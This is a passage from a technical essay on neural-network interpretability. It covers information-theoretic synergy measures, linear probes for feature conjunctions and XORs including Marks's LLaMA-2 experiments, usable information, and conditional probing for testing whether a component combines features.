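These figures are averages over all inputs, and a conjunction detector is inactive on nearly all of them. When it is active, it indicates that a one-in-10,000 combination has occurred, which provides 13.3 bits of information. Ranking neurons by average bits would therefore put detectors of rare combinations near the bottom, however important they are on the inputs where they respond.

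Correlation between features has a larger effect. Suppose A and B always coincide, and each is still present half the time. Then A AND B equals A, and it carries 1 bit about the pair, 1 bit about A and 1 bit about B. Its net synergy is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 because the same bit is subtracted twice. If A and B agree on only 80% of inputs, the net synergy of A AND B is still negative, at −0.25.

The neuron's weights, four activations and contrast are the same in all these cases, and only the data differ. "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together in text more often than they would if they were independent, so a neuron that detects the full name could have positive net synergy on an artificial list of names and negative net synergy on Wikipedia.

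Real activations are continuous, and researchers often sort them into bins before counting, which can also change the result. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, use bins because slower estimators would be impractical throughout training, but they acknowledge that even moderate coarsening can cause substantial errors. For example, the neuron A + 2B has no net synergy, but if its outputs 1 and 2 fall in the same bin, the binned neuron is equivalent to A + B and has a net synergy of 0.5.

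Small samples add a further bias. For three variables with L levels each and N observations, Van Santen and colleagues give the bias of the simplest estimate of co-information as −(L − 1)³/(2N ln 2) bits, which means that net synergy is overestimated. With ten levels and 10,000 observations, the overestimate is about 0.05 bits on average, even if the true value is zero.

### A ceiling on what the neuron can add

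It is tempting to read net synergy as information that the neuron holds over and above the features. But a neuron that is a function of the features can't hold any. Let Y be anything an observer wants to know, such as whether the person plays basketball. Once the observer knows A and B, the neuron's further contribution is

I(n;Y|A,B) = H(n|A,B) − H(n|A,B,Y)

Since A and B determine n, both terms on the right are zero. The neuron therefore adds no bits about any Y. The same is true with a thousand features, provided the list includes every feature that affects the neuron. Random noise inside the network doesn't change this, as long as the noise is unrelated to Y.

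This holds even for A XOR B, whose information is all synergistic. Neither feature accounts for it alone, but the observer has both.

If a component provides more information than a set of per-feature readouts, either the readouts are imperfect or the component responds to something other than the listed features. A conjunction neuron that adds no information beyond the readouts can still be useful, because it can save later layers a computational step.

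### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Net synergy is synergy minus redundancy, so a value of zero can mean that both are absent or that they cancel. Suppose A and B each consist of two bits. One bit is the same in both, and the others are independent. If a component outputs the shared bit and the XOR of the other two, it carries 2 bits about the pair and 1 bit about each feature. Its net synergy is 0 because the shared bit, which can be obtained from either feature, cancels the XOR bit, which requires both.

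Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to separate such effects. It treats some variables as sources and one as the target, and divides the sources' information about the target into parts. With features A and B as the sources and n as the target, there are four: a redundant part R that either feature supplies, a part U_A unique to A, a part U_B unique to B, and a synergistic part S that only the two together supply. They must satisfy

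- I(n;A) = R + U_A
- I(n;B) = R + U_B
- I(n;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

Subtracting the first two equations from the third shows that net synergy is S − R. But the three equations have four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of them, usually redundancy, to calculate the others. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Researchers have proposed many properties that a good definition should have, but no definition can satisfy them all because some are incompatible.

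Van Santen and colleagues show that if no part may be negative, redundancy for A AND B can be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits, which puts synergy anywhere from 0.189 to 0.5. They also apply several named definitions to standard examples. Hi-Fi, which began as a method for ranking the importance of variables, sets redundancy as low as possible. Minimum mutual information (MMI) sets it as high as possible, at the smaller of I(n;A) and I(n;B). BROJA uses the least information A could add to B across all distributions that preserve how each feature alone relates to the target. The table gives the synergy in bits for independent features, each present half the time.

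| Definition | A AND B | A XOR B | A + B | A + 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0.19 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| BROJA | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| MMI | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The additive neuron A + B has more synergy than the conjunction in every row, and under BROJA and MMI it has as much as XOR. Changing the definition of synergy therefore doesn't make it a valid test for interaction.

The last column illustrates the dispute. The value of A + 2B determines two independent features exactly, but MMI assigns it a full bit of redundancy and a full bit of synergy because it treats equal amounts of information as the same information. According to Liardi and colleagues, Harder and colleagues raised this objection to Williams and Beer's original measure, I_min, which gives the same result here. The right result for A AND B is less obvious. The absence of either feature is enough to predict that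 the neuron is silent, so some of the information A and B provide about it could reasonably count as shared. Van Santen and colleagues regard both extremes as defensible here.

They also offer a test for the part of synergy that requires a three-way relation between the variables, beyond what the pairwise relations imply. It detects XOR, for which this part is 1 bit. For both A + B and A AND B this part is zero, because the pairwise frequencies determine how often each combination of the three variables occurs. If noise makes the output of A AND B wrong 10% of the time, the three-way part rises to 0.077 bits, and the test detects it.

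The number of parts grows extremely fast with more sources, because the parts also include terms such as "available from A alone, or from B and C together".

| Sources | Parts | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

A full decomposition is therefore infeasible for a layer with thousands of features, so researchers analyse pairs or small groups, or use a single summary number. Westphal and colleagues, for example, add the information each input carries alone to the information the remaining inputs carry together, average these sums over all inputs, and compare the result with the information in the full set. For two inputs their formula reduces to net synergy, so it also gives 0.5 for A + B.

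### Synergy in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest claim about synergy in language models. The researchers studied models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, along with DeepSeek V2 Lite. The models generated 100 tokens for each prompt, and the prompts fell into six categories, from grammar correction to emotional intelligence. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. In DeepSeek they did this for experts, which are blocks of the network that the model selects between.

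This decomposition applies to pairs of heads, not to features or neurons. The sources are the two heads' current output lengths, and the target is their output lengths at the next token. An extension called integrated information decomposition divides the information between the current and next lengths into 16 terms. The study defines synergy as the term for information that is synergistic now and remains so at the next token, and defines redundancy likewise. For each head, it averages both terms over all pairs that include that head, then ranks heads by how far synergy outweighs redundancy.

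Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has public training snapshots, this pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding noise to random or redundant heads. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' g about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). The differences were not significant under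 supervised training.

Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in units of the spread between runs. A value of 5.0 means that the groups barely overlap, but the gain in accuracy can still be modest if the runs differ little. A more serious problem is that the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers. Random and redundant heads differ from them in position as well as in synergy, so we can't tell from these comparisons which of the two matters. Random heads drawn from the same layers would be a better control.

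Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list two other limits of their study. They did not analyse MLP layers, and reducing a head's output to a single length discards most of it. Sources also differ on which definition of redundancy the study used. Its methods section gives I_min, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe it as using MMI. The two definitions agree on the examples that Van Santen and colleagues tabulate.

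### Is synergy evidence of integration?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues write that synergy "precisely quantifies whether a system synthesises inputs into integrated representations". Riedl and Rosas defend a related view for AI systems in general. They argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" so loosely that their claims can't be compared or refuted, and they propose that behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. This condition has the advantages that a system can fail it and that it distinguishes parts that all carry the same signal from parts that contribute different pieces, both of which people describe as integrated. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) applies the idea to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, and derives four measures of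 integration from synergy.

Van Santen and colleagues argue, however, that claims about mechanism, such as two sources acting jointly on a target, need assumptions from outside the data. They simulated binary targets whose log-odds were a sum of separate effects of two sources. MMI reported synergy in 86% of these cases. In 46% it reported synergy although there was no net synergy, so the reported synergy came entirely from the choice of definition. When they added an interaction term, 44% of MMI's synergy still came from that choice. "No interaction" here means that the effects add in the log-odds; they would generally not add on the scale of probabilities. This qualification doesn't apply to the neuron A + B, because its value is itself the sum.

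Part of the disagreement is over what integration means. If it means only that predicting the output requires both inputs, A + B qualifies. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) use "synergy" in this way in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*. They call two steps of a model's reasoning synergistic when one computes 3x, the other computes 2y and the answer is 3x + 2y, because neither step is enough alone. But they formally define synergy with BROJA, which gives zero for this example if x and y are independent and can only be 0 or 1, because the four possible answers are all different. BROJA gives zero for A + 2B for the same reason. Riedl and Rosas also accept that an additive mechanism can generate synergy, and report an example from human-AI collaboration. They also say that the theory doesn't determine the choice of parts, target, timescale or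 redundancy measure, and that any claim holds only relative to those choices.

If integration means that the parts influence one another, synergy can even fall as integration rises. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) finds this in coupled random walkers, whose synergy under MMI falls as the coupling between them becomes stronger. It concludes that this kind of synergy is more a measure of how far the parts complement each other than of whether they interact. When the researchers perturbed the system rather than just observing it, synergy as a share of the total information rose with the coupling. Intervention doesn't solve the problem for a neuron, however, because A + B has a net synergy of 0.5 when A and B are set by independent coin flips.

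## What can a linear probe show about combinations of features?

Later parts of a network mostly read weighted sums over a whole layer, not single neurons, so an interaction too weak to notice in any one neuron could still be clear in the layer. Researchers can look for it with linear probes, which also read the whole layer. They can train a probe for "the name is Michael Jordan" as easily as one for "the first name is Michael". High accuracy on a conjunction like the full name does not show that the layer has combined the features, though the same inference nearly holds for XOR, which is true when exactly one of the features is present.

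### Reading AND from a layer that only adds

Suppose that each feature just adds its direction to the layer. The layer's activation vector is then

x = x₀ + A·a + B·d

where x₀ is the activation with neither feature, a is the direction for A and d is the direction for B. A probe with weights w gives this vector the score w·x. If we choose w so that each feature adds 1 and leave out the constant w·x₀, the scores are as follows.

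| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A XOR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A threshold of 1.5 separates the case where both features are present from the other three, so the probe classifies A AND B perfectly even though nothing in the layer responds to the pair. The probe's own threshold computes the conjunction, just as the bias does in the neuron ReLU(A + B − 1). A successful AND probe is therefore no evidence that the network has computed the conjunction.

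The probe can work even if the two directions aren't perpendicular. If they overlap by 0.31, as in the pentagon, setting w to a + d gives a score of 1.31 for either feature alone and 2.62 for both. The probe fails if the directions are exactly opposite, as in the layer that outputs A − B, where "both" and "neither" produce the same activation. Features that vary in strength can also cause errors. If two activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each feature counts as present above 0.5, the best threshold on their sum classifies the conjunction correctly on about 92% of inputs.

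A stricter test requires the probe to output the value of A AND B, not just a score on the right side of a threshold. No linear probe can pass this test on an additive layer. Its scores have a contrast of 0 and the target has a contrast of 1, so at least one of the four scores must be off by ¼ or more. The closest possible scores are −¼ when neither feature is present, ¼ when only one is, and ¾ when both are. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a similar standard, under which a feature is linearly accessible only if a weighted sum comes within a fixed error of its value. If the allowed error is below ¼, A AND B is not linearly accessible in an additive layer, even though a probe can classify it perfectly.

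### Why XOR is different

No threshold on the scores 0, 1, 1 and 2 separates the two cases that score 1 from the other two. Changing the weights doesn't help, for the same reason that additive scores failed for the basketball players. The scores for "A only" and "B only" always have the same sum as the scores for "both" and "neither", so the first two can't both be above the threshold unless at least one of the others is too.

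The probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if they are equally common. Noise doesn't raise this limit if it has the same distribution in all four cases. Because the two sums are equal, at least one single-feature case, say "A only", has a score no higher than one of the other cases, say "both". With the same noise on each, the probe outputs "yes" for "A only" no more often than for "both". The correct output is "yes" for "A only" and "no" for "both", so the probe's accuracies on these two cases add up to at most 100%. Even with perfect accuracy on the remaining two, the average over all four is at most 75%.

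Both conditions matter. If A and B are independent and each is present on 1% of inputs, a probe for A OR B also classifies XOR correctly on 99.99% of inputs, because it fails only when both features are present. The noise can also differ between cases. Suppose the score for "both" is 0.4 on 90% of those inputs and 16.4 on the other 10%. Its average is still 2, so the average effects of the features still add, but a threshold of 0.5 now classifies XOR correctly 97.5% of the time.

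An XOR probe that beats 75% on balanced data therefore shows that the activations depend non-additively on the combination of features, though their averages may still be additive. The dataset can cause this dependence if some third property is more common when exactly one of the features is present. If the researchers have ruled this out, the non-additive dependence in the layer must come from the network's computation.

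That something need not be an XOR. Suppose a conjunction neuron adds a direction g of its own:

x = x₀ + A·a + B·d + AB·g

If g is not a combination of a and d, a probe can read XOR as A + B − 2AB, and it can read any other function of the two features similarly. Without noise, this works even when g is very short, because the probe can use a larger weight. An XOR probe therefore detects any kind of interaction, including interactions that may be too weak to affect the rest of the network.

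A failed linear probe is harder to interpret, because the layer may still contain the information. In an additive layer, a linear probe can't read the XOR of A and B, but a nonlinear probe could, since A and B determine it. Linear probes can also fail to read single features. Garg and colleagues consider layers that store features additively, with at most k active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover all the features from a number of neurons that grows roughly in proportion to k, but linear probes need a number that grows roughly with k² in the worst case. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) finds that growth in proportion to k is enough if linear probes only have to succeed with high probability.

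### Marks's experiments

The debate about XOR probes began with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a direction representing what a language model treats as true, without using labelled examples. CCS compares two versions of a text, for instance one with "true" added and one with "false", and subtracts each version's average activation so that a probe can't read the added word. Google DeepMind researchers found that CCS could instead pick up irrelevant features, such as whether a text contained "banana" or "shed". Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, explained in an online discussion that the subtraction removes the direction for whether "true" was added, but not the direction for the XOR of this feature and the irrelevant one.

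*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) describes how Sam Marks set out to refute this and ended up agreeing with Shah. Marks called the general claim "representation of arbitrary XORs". In its strongest form, it says that whenever linear probes can read two features from a language model, they can also read their XOR, even if the model has no apparent use for it. Shah had made the claim only for the case he was studying, though he guessed that XORs were common in neural networks.

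Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and 1,500 negated ones. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained probes on the layer 14 activations of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop, and tested them on the 20% of statements he held out. The most important pair of features was "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'", because their XOR has no natural meaning. Probes for XOR reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case he examined.

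The probe can't have achieved this result by memorising cities. The layer has 5,120 dimensions and there were only 2,400 training statements, so a probe could have fitted any labels during training. But a statement and its negation start with the same name and have opposite truth values, so their XOR labels are opposite. A probe that had memorised a city's label from one would get the other wrong.

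Other XORs in the experiment are less surprising. For example, "contains 'not'" XOR "is true" is the same property as "the city is in the country named", because negation reverses the truth of a statement. A model that can classify these statements as true or false probably computes that property anyway.

Marks also tried placing the names at the end, and using random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In another test, he subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each one, and did the same for the statements without negation. Probes could no longer detect "contains 'not'", but they could still detect its XORs with the other features. Shah had used this effect to explain the behaviour of CCS.

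For comparison, Marks shuffled the model's weights within each parameter, which erases what the model learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still detect "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'", but the XOR probe reached at most 75% accuracy. The XOR in the trained model therefore seems to depend on something the model learned, not just on its size and architecture. However, the main results come from a single layer, so they don't show where in the network the interaction arises.

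Readers who tried similar experiments got weaker results. One tested a different model on the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes were more than 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% accurate on the XOR, though the reader had low confidence in this result. Others reported that XOR accuracy in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

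### Useful features or by-products?

Shah suggested that XORs are useful to the model because a direction for A XOR B gives later layers access to every other function of the two features. Neuroscientists have made a similar case for nonlinear mixed selectivity. In an additive layer, the four combinations of A and B lie in a plane. An interaction can move one combination out of that plane, which makes more functions linearly readable. Shi and colleagues describe recordings from prefrontal neurons that reached the highest dimension the analysis could measure after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling. A simulated population in which each neuron responded to only one variable did not reach that dimension, even with the same level of noise.

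Marks objected that the XOR of "true" and "banana" is clearly useless, so a model that computed it would have to be computing XORs indiscriminately. The model would then also need some way to avoid computing XORs of XORs. One commenter found indiscriminate computation plausible because early layers process a text before it is clear which combinations matter. If so, XORs should become less common in models trained to be sparse or compressed into smaller ones.

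A layer can make only a limited number of XORs readable, and the number of possible XORs grows exponentially with the number of features if each XOR can combine any number of them. Another commenter used a theorem about matrices to show that a layer needs at least about 2^(N/2) dimensions for linear probes to read the XOR of every subset of N features without error. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions per layer, which is enough for at most 24 features. The strongest form of the claim is therefore false for any model of this size with more than 24 features, although the bound doesn't rule out XORs of pairs.

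XORs could also be a by-product of other computations. Marks thought the most likely explanation was that a model computes many useful features that are slightly correlated with A AND B, and that a probe can add up these weak signals. But he found it surprising that there would be enough of these signals to give near-perfect accuracy for two unrelated features.

He rejected a simpler version, in which large networks mix features by chance, because the XOR probe failed on the shuffled model. That comparison isn't conclusive. One commenter passed artificial features through ten random ReLU networks and found that XORs became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Another pointed out that the shuffled model lacks the general-purpose representations that training produces, so the comparison can't rule out that readable XORs are a by-product of those representations.

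Interference during computation would have a similar effect. Suppose some attention heads copy both "Alice" and "not" to the end of the sentence. Because softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, these heads may copy less of "Alice" when "not" is present. The contribution of "Alice" to the layer then depends on whether the sentence contains "not". If this difference is consistent, it acts as the direction g. The commenter who proposed this expected shared neurons in MLP layers to behave similarly.

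A by-product of this kind should be weaker than the features themselves, and Marks's data fit this prediction. When he ranked perpendicular directions by how much the activations varied along them, "contains 'not'" appeared in the first and "starts with Alice" in the third, but their XOR did not appear until about the sixth. However, Shah's explanation also fits the data, because a model might use less capacity for XORs if they are less useful than the original features.

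### When an unrelated feature changes

Readable XORs could make probes for single features less reliable. Suppose researchers train a probe for A, "the statement is true", on examples where B, "the text is about geography", is always absent. On these examples, A and A XOR B always have the same value, so the probe may rely on both. When B is present, A XOR B has the opposite value from A.

The harm this does depends on how strong the XOR is. Suppose the directions for A, B and the XOR are all perpendicular to each other, and the direction for A has length 1 and the direction for the XOR has length r. A natural probe for A uses the difference between the average activations with and without A as its weights, and puts the threshold halfway between the two average scores.

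| r | Score without A, B absent | Score with A, B absent | Threshold | Score without A, B present | Score with A, B present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 1 |

If the XOR is as strong as A, the probe can't tell statements with A from those without it when B is present. Marks pointed out that this conflicts with experience, since probes often work reasonably well on new kinds of data. If the XOR is half as strong as A, the probe is still right in every case, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75. Shah made this point in his reply to Marks. Readable XORs don't by themselves make probes fail, though a smaller gap leaves less room for noise.

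In Marks's experiment, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" was less reliable on negated ones. The second probe may have learned whether the city is in the country named, rather than whether the statement is true, because the two always agree in statements without "not" and always disagree in statements with it. The city's location is a useful feature in its own right, so the weaker transfer doesn't require an arbitrary XOR.

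Shah saw the general problem as an ordinary spurious correlation, since A and A XOR B are perfectly correlated in the training data. Marks agreed but thought the problem would be harder to fix. For a known feature B, researchers can break the correlation by including examples with and without it. They can't do this for features they haven't thought of, let alone for every combination.

### Evidence since 2024

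A toy model shows how XORs can arise as a by-product of training a network to compute ANDs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of ReLU neurons on 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time, so that a linear readout could recover the AND of every pair. For any two inputs, the trained neurons fell into four groups with different response patterns. A weighted sum of the groups can reproduce any function of the two inputs, including XOR.

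The toy model also suggests why probes for single features may still work on new data. In Newgas's example, the weights needed to read XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for reading one input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe trained only on examples without B should learn A rather than A XOR B. Newgas notes that some settings can reverse this. Similar readouts were possible even when the first layer had random weights, which is another reason not to treat Marks's shuffled model as representative of random networks in general.

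This makes the by-product explanation more credible, but results from a network with one hidden layer and nearly independent inputs can't establish what causes the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks's experiments cover a few pairs of features, so they don't establish the claim for arbitrary pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that evidence of a linear representation for one feature doesn't carry over to another, and that features which look the same may differ between datasets. That caution applies at least as much to XORs of features.

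Even near-perfect probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the information. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks Ministral 3 8B Reasoning as it evaluates Boolean expressions step by step. Probes could still read the answer to one step with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two. By then, however, manifold capacity, a measure of how well the layer's overall geometry separates the possible answers, had fallen almost to chance level. The model needed these answers for its task, whereas the XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no known use. Marks's definition of "linearly represents" requires only that an accurate probe exists, though he says he would normally also require the model to use the direction.

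## How can a component be tested against per-feature readouts?

Marks's probes read a whole layer, so their success could not show which components had combined "Alice" with "not", or whether the model used the result. Researchers can test a single component by varying A and B separately, measuring how the component's activation depends on them, and comparing the component with separate readouts of A and B. They can then change the activation to see whether the model behaves differently.

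### Inputs for all four combinations

The first step is to build inputs with neither feature, with A only, with B only and with both. For the names, this could mean putting "Tim Duncan", "Michael Duncan", "Tim Jordan" and "Michael Jordan" into each of a few hundred sentences. The four groups then differ only in the name, and the contrast is an average over those sentences.

The groups should be equally large, because natural text contains very few examples with both features present. If A and B occur independently with frequencies p and q, an interaction contrast of γ contributes γ²p(1 − p)q(1 − q) to the variance of the activation. This is γ²/16 when each feature is present on half the inputs. When each is present on 1% of inputs, it is about 640 times smaller, and an additive model of the same neuron will look almost perfect.

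The features should also be equally strong in each group. If a neuron outputs exactly A + B, but the model represents each name 40% more strongly in "Michael Jordan" than in other names, the activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2.8, which gives a contrast of 0.8 even though the neuron is purely additive. An earlier part of the network produced this interaction. To avoid attributing it to the neuron, researchers can measure the strength of both features at the neuron's input and keep only examples where the strengths match across groups.

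### An additive model and a product term

Suppose the average activations for the four groups are 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. The contrast is 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.8. The second step is to fit an additive model, with a baseline and one effect for each feature, and compare its predictions with the averages.

| Input | Average activation | Best additive model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
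| A only | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The additive model is −0.2 + 0.7A + 0.8B. With equal-sized groups, an additive fit always misses each group's average by a quarter of the contrast. Adding a product term gives 0.3A + 0.4B + 0.8AB, which matches all four averages. The coefficient of A falls from 0.7 to 0.3 because it now measures the effect of "Michael" when the surname is Duncan, rather than the average effect across both surnames. When the surname is Jordan, the effect is 1.1.

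A high share of explained variance doesn't justify ignoring an interaction. The additive model accounts for 88% of the variance between the four averages, even though the interaction makes up more than half of the response to the full name (0.8 out of 1.5).

Adding a term to a model never worsens its fit to the training data, so the two models should be compared on new inputs. If individual activations scatter around their group averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, the squared error on new inputs is about 0.29 for the additive model and about 0.25 for the model with the product term. The sample must also be large enough to detect the contrast. With equal groups, the standard error of the contrast is 0.1 for 400 inputs but 0.45 for 20, where a contrast of 0.8 could easily be noise. The new inputs should use new sentences, since both models may have fitted quirks of the sentences in the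 training data.

This step establishes an interaction, but not a strict conjunction detector, since either name alone activates the neuron.

### What the neuron adds to two readouts

The third step tests whether the component adds information to the two readouts. Researchers predict A AND B from the readouts alone, then add the component's activation as an input and measure how much the prediction improves. For example, suppose that A and B are independent and each is present half the time. Suppose also that each readout is wrong on 10% of inputs, with independent errors, and that the component is a neuron that computes A AND B without noise.

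| Readouts | Share of inputs | Chance that both features are present | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 25% | 81% | 0.70 bits |
| One positive | 50% | 9% | 0.44 bits |
| Both negative | 25% | 1% | 0.08 bits |

An observer has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the conjunction before seeing the readouts and 0.41 bits on average afterwards. The neuron removes the remaining uncertainty, so it adds 0.41 bits of information. With perfect readouts it would add none, because a function of the features can't add information about them once they are known.

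Neurons that don't combine the features can also score 0.41 bits, or nearly half that, so the score alone doesn't show that this neuron combines them.

| Neuron | Bits added, readouts 10% wrong | Bits added, readouts 1% wrong | Bits added, perfect readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 |
| A + B | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 |
| A | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |

A gain can thus reflect only poor readouts. This can be checked by improving the readouts, for instance with more training examples or a nonlinear probe, and seeing whether the gain shrinks. If it falls towards zero, the component was only making up for the readouts' errors. If it levels off above zero, the readouts may lack access to something that the component receives, or the component may respond to a property that nobody listed.

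The table also assumes that the predictor can combine the two readouts in any way. If the predictor can only add them up, a component can get credit for a trivial calculation. Logistic regression, for example, turns a weighted sum into a probability, so even perfect readouts of A and B don't help it predict A XOR B. With the conjunction neuron as a third input, it can predict XOR perfectly, a gain of one full bit, even though the two readouts already determined the answer. If the predictor also receives the product of the two readouts from the start, adding the neuron gains nothing.

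### Usable information

Both answers in the XOR example are correct for some observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise by defining information relative to a set V of prediction rules, which they call a predictive family. Each rule f takes an observation x and returns a probability for every possible value y of the target Y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can achieve:

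H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f\[x\](y)

(Strictly, it is the infimum, because the best rule may only exist as a limit.) Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest penalty achievable without any observation. The family must include rules that ignore X, so usable information is never negative.

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information is proportional to the variance that linear regression explains. A result reported as variance explained and one reported in bits may therefore measure the same kind of quantity for different observers.

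The most important difference between usable information and mutual information is that a calculation on X can increase its usable information about Y but not its mutual information with Y. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a reader who can't decrypt the message can use only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features computed from data, which add no new information but can make existing information more usable.

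If later components only read weighted sums, a neuron that computes A AND B lets them recover A XOR B, which they can't get from the separate readouts of A and B alone. The result also depends on how the researcher scores predictions. With perfect readouts and A AND B as the target, linear regression explains two thirds of the variance, and adding the neuron raises this to 100%. Logistic regression can already predict A AND B from the two readouts as accurately as one likes, so the neuron adds nothing. Calling both methods "the linear baseline" would hide this difference.

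Limiting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that, for families of limited complexity, an estimate from samples is close to the true value with high probability. For linear regression, their bound on the error halves when the number of examples quadruples. Estimates of mutual information for high-dimensional activations have no comparable guarantee. Some of the estimators they discuss can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and the variance of others grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

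An average gain doesn't show which inputs it comes from. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single inputs, which can be negative when an observation makes the prediction worse. The gain from adding a neuron can be measured for single inputs in the same way. In the case with 10% errors, when both features are present, the conjunction neuron improves the prediction by 0.30 bits if both readouts are right, 3.5 bits if one is wrong, and 6.6 bits if both are wrong. When a gain is concentrated on the readouts' mistakes, as it is here, it probably comes from poor readouts.

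### Conditional probing

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make the comparison by training two probes, one on a baseline together with the activations of interest and the other on the baseline with zeros in place of those activations. The difference in performance estimates what the activations contribute beyond the baseline. Researchers had more commonly trained one probe on the activations alone and another on the baseline alone, then subtracted the second probe's score from the first's, a method Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing.

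The two procedures can give results with opposite signs. The neuron that tracks only A carries 0.31 bits about A AND B, and the two readouts with 10% errors together carry 0.40 bits. Baselined probing gives 0.31 − 0.40 = −0.09 bits, which suggests that the neuron adds nothing to the readouts. Conditional probing gives the 0.18 bits from the table, because the neuron corrects errors in the readout of A while the other readout supplies information about B.

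Hewitt and colleagues used a word's embedding, its representation before the network has seen the context, as the baseline and measured how much later layers contributed to predicting the word's part of speech. In ELMo, an early language model with two layers that use context, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap. For labels that describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. In the twelve-layer model RoBERTa, the apparent decay of part-of-speech information in later layers was limited to information already available from the embedding. For named entities and sentiment, both procedures showed the same trend.

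To test a component for joint information, researchers can use the readouts of A and B as the baseline instead of an embedding, and then choose a family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues used linear functions followed by softmax, and deliberately avoided claiming that any family is the right one. With linear probes, the conjunction neuron would add a full bit of information about XOR. I would therefore run the comparison twice, once with linear probes and once with probes flexible enough to combine the readouts. A gain that appears only with linear probes shows that the component has done a useful calculation, while one that remains with the flexible probes shows that the component carries information missing from the readouts.

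### Removing only the interaction

None of this shows that the network uses the component's response to the pair. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, with a successful probe near the bottom. A claim near the top requires researchers to intervene on the feature and measure a change in behaviour. The fourth step is therefore to intervene on the non-additive part of the activation.

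For the neuron with averages 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5, the simplest intervention subtracts 0.8 from the activation only when both features are present. The averages become 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, so each feature keeps its separate effect, but the neuron's overall average falls. Another version subtracts 0.2 when both or neither feature is present and adds 0.2 when exactly one is. This preserves the overall average and the average effect of each feature, but lowers the activation for "neither" to −0.2, which a ReLU neuron cannot produce. If the two versions lead to different conclusions, the behaviour probably depends on the side effects of the intervention.

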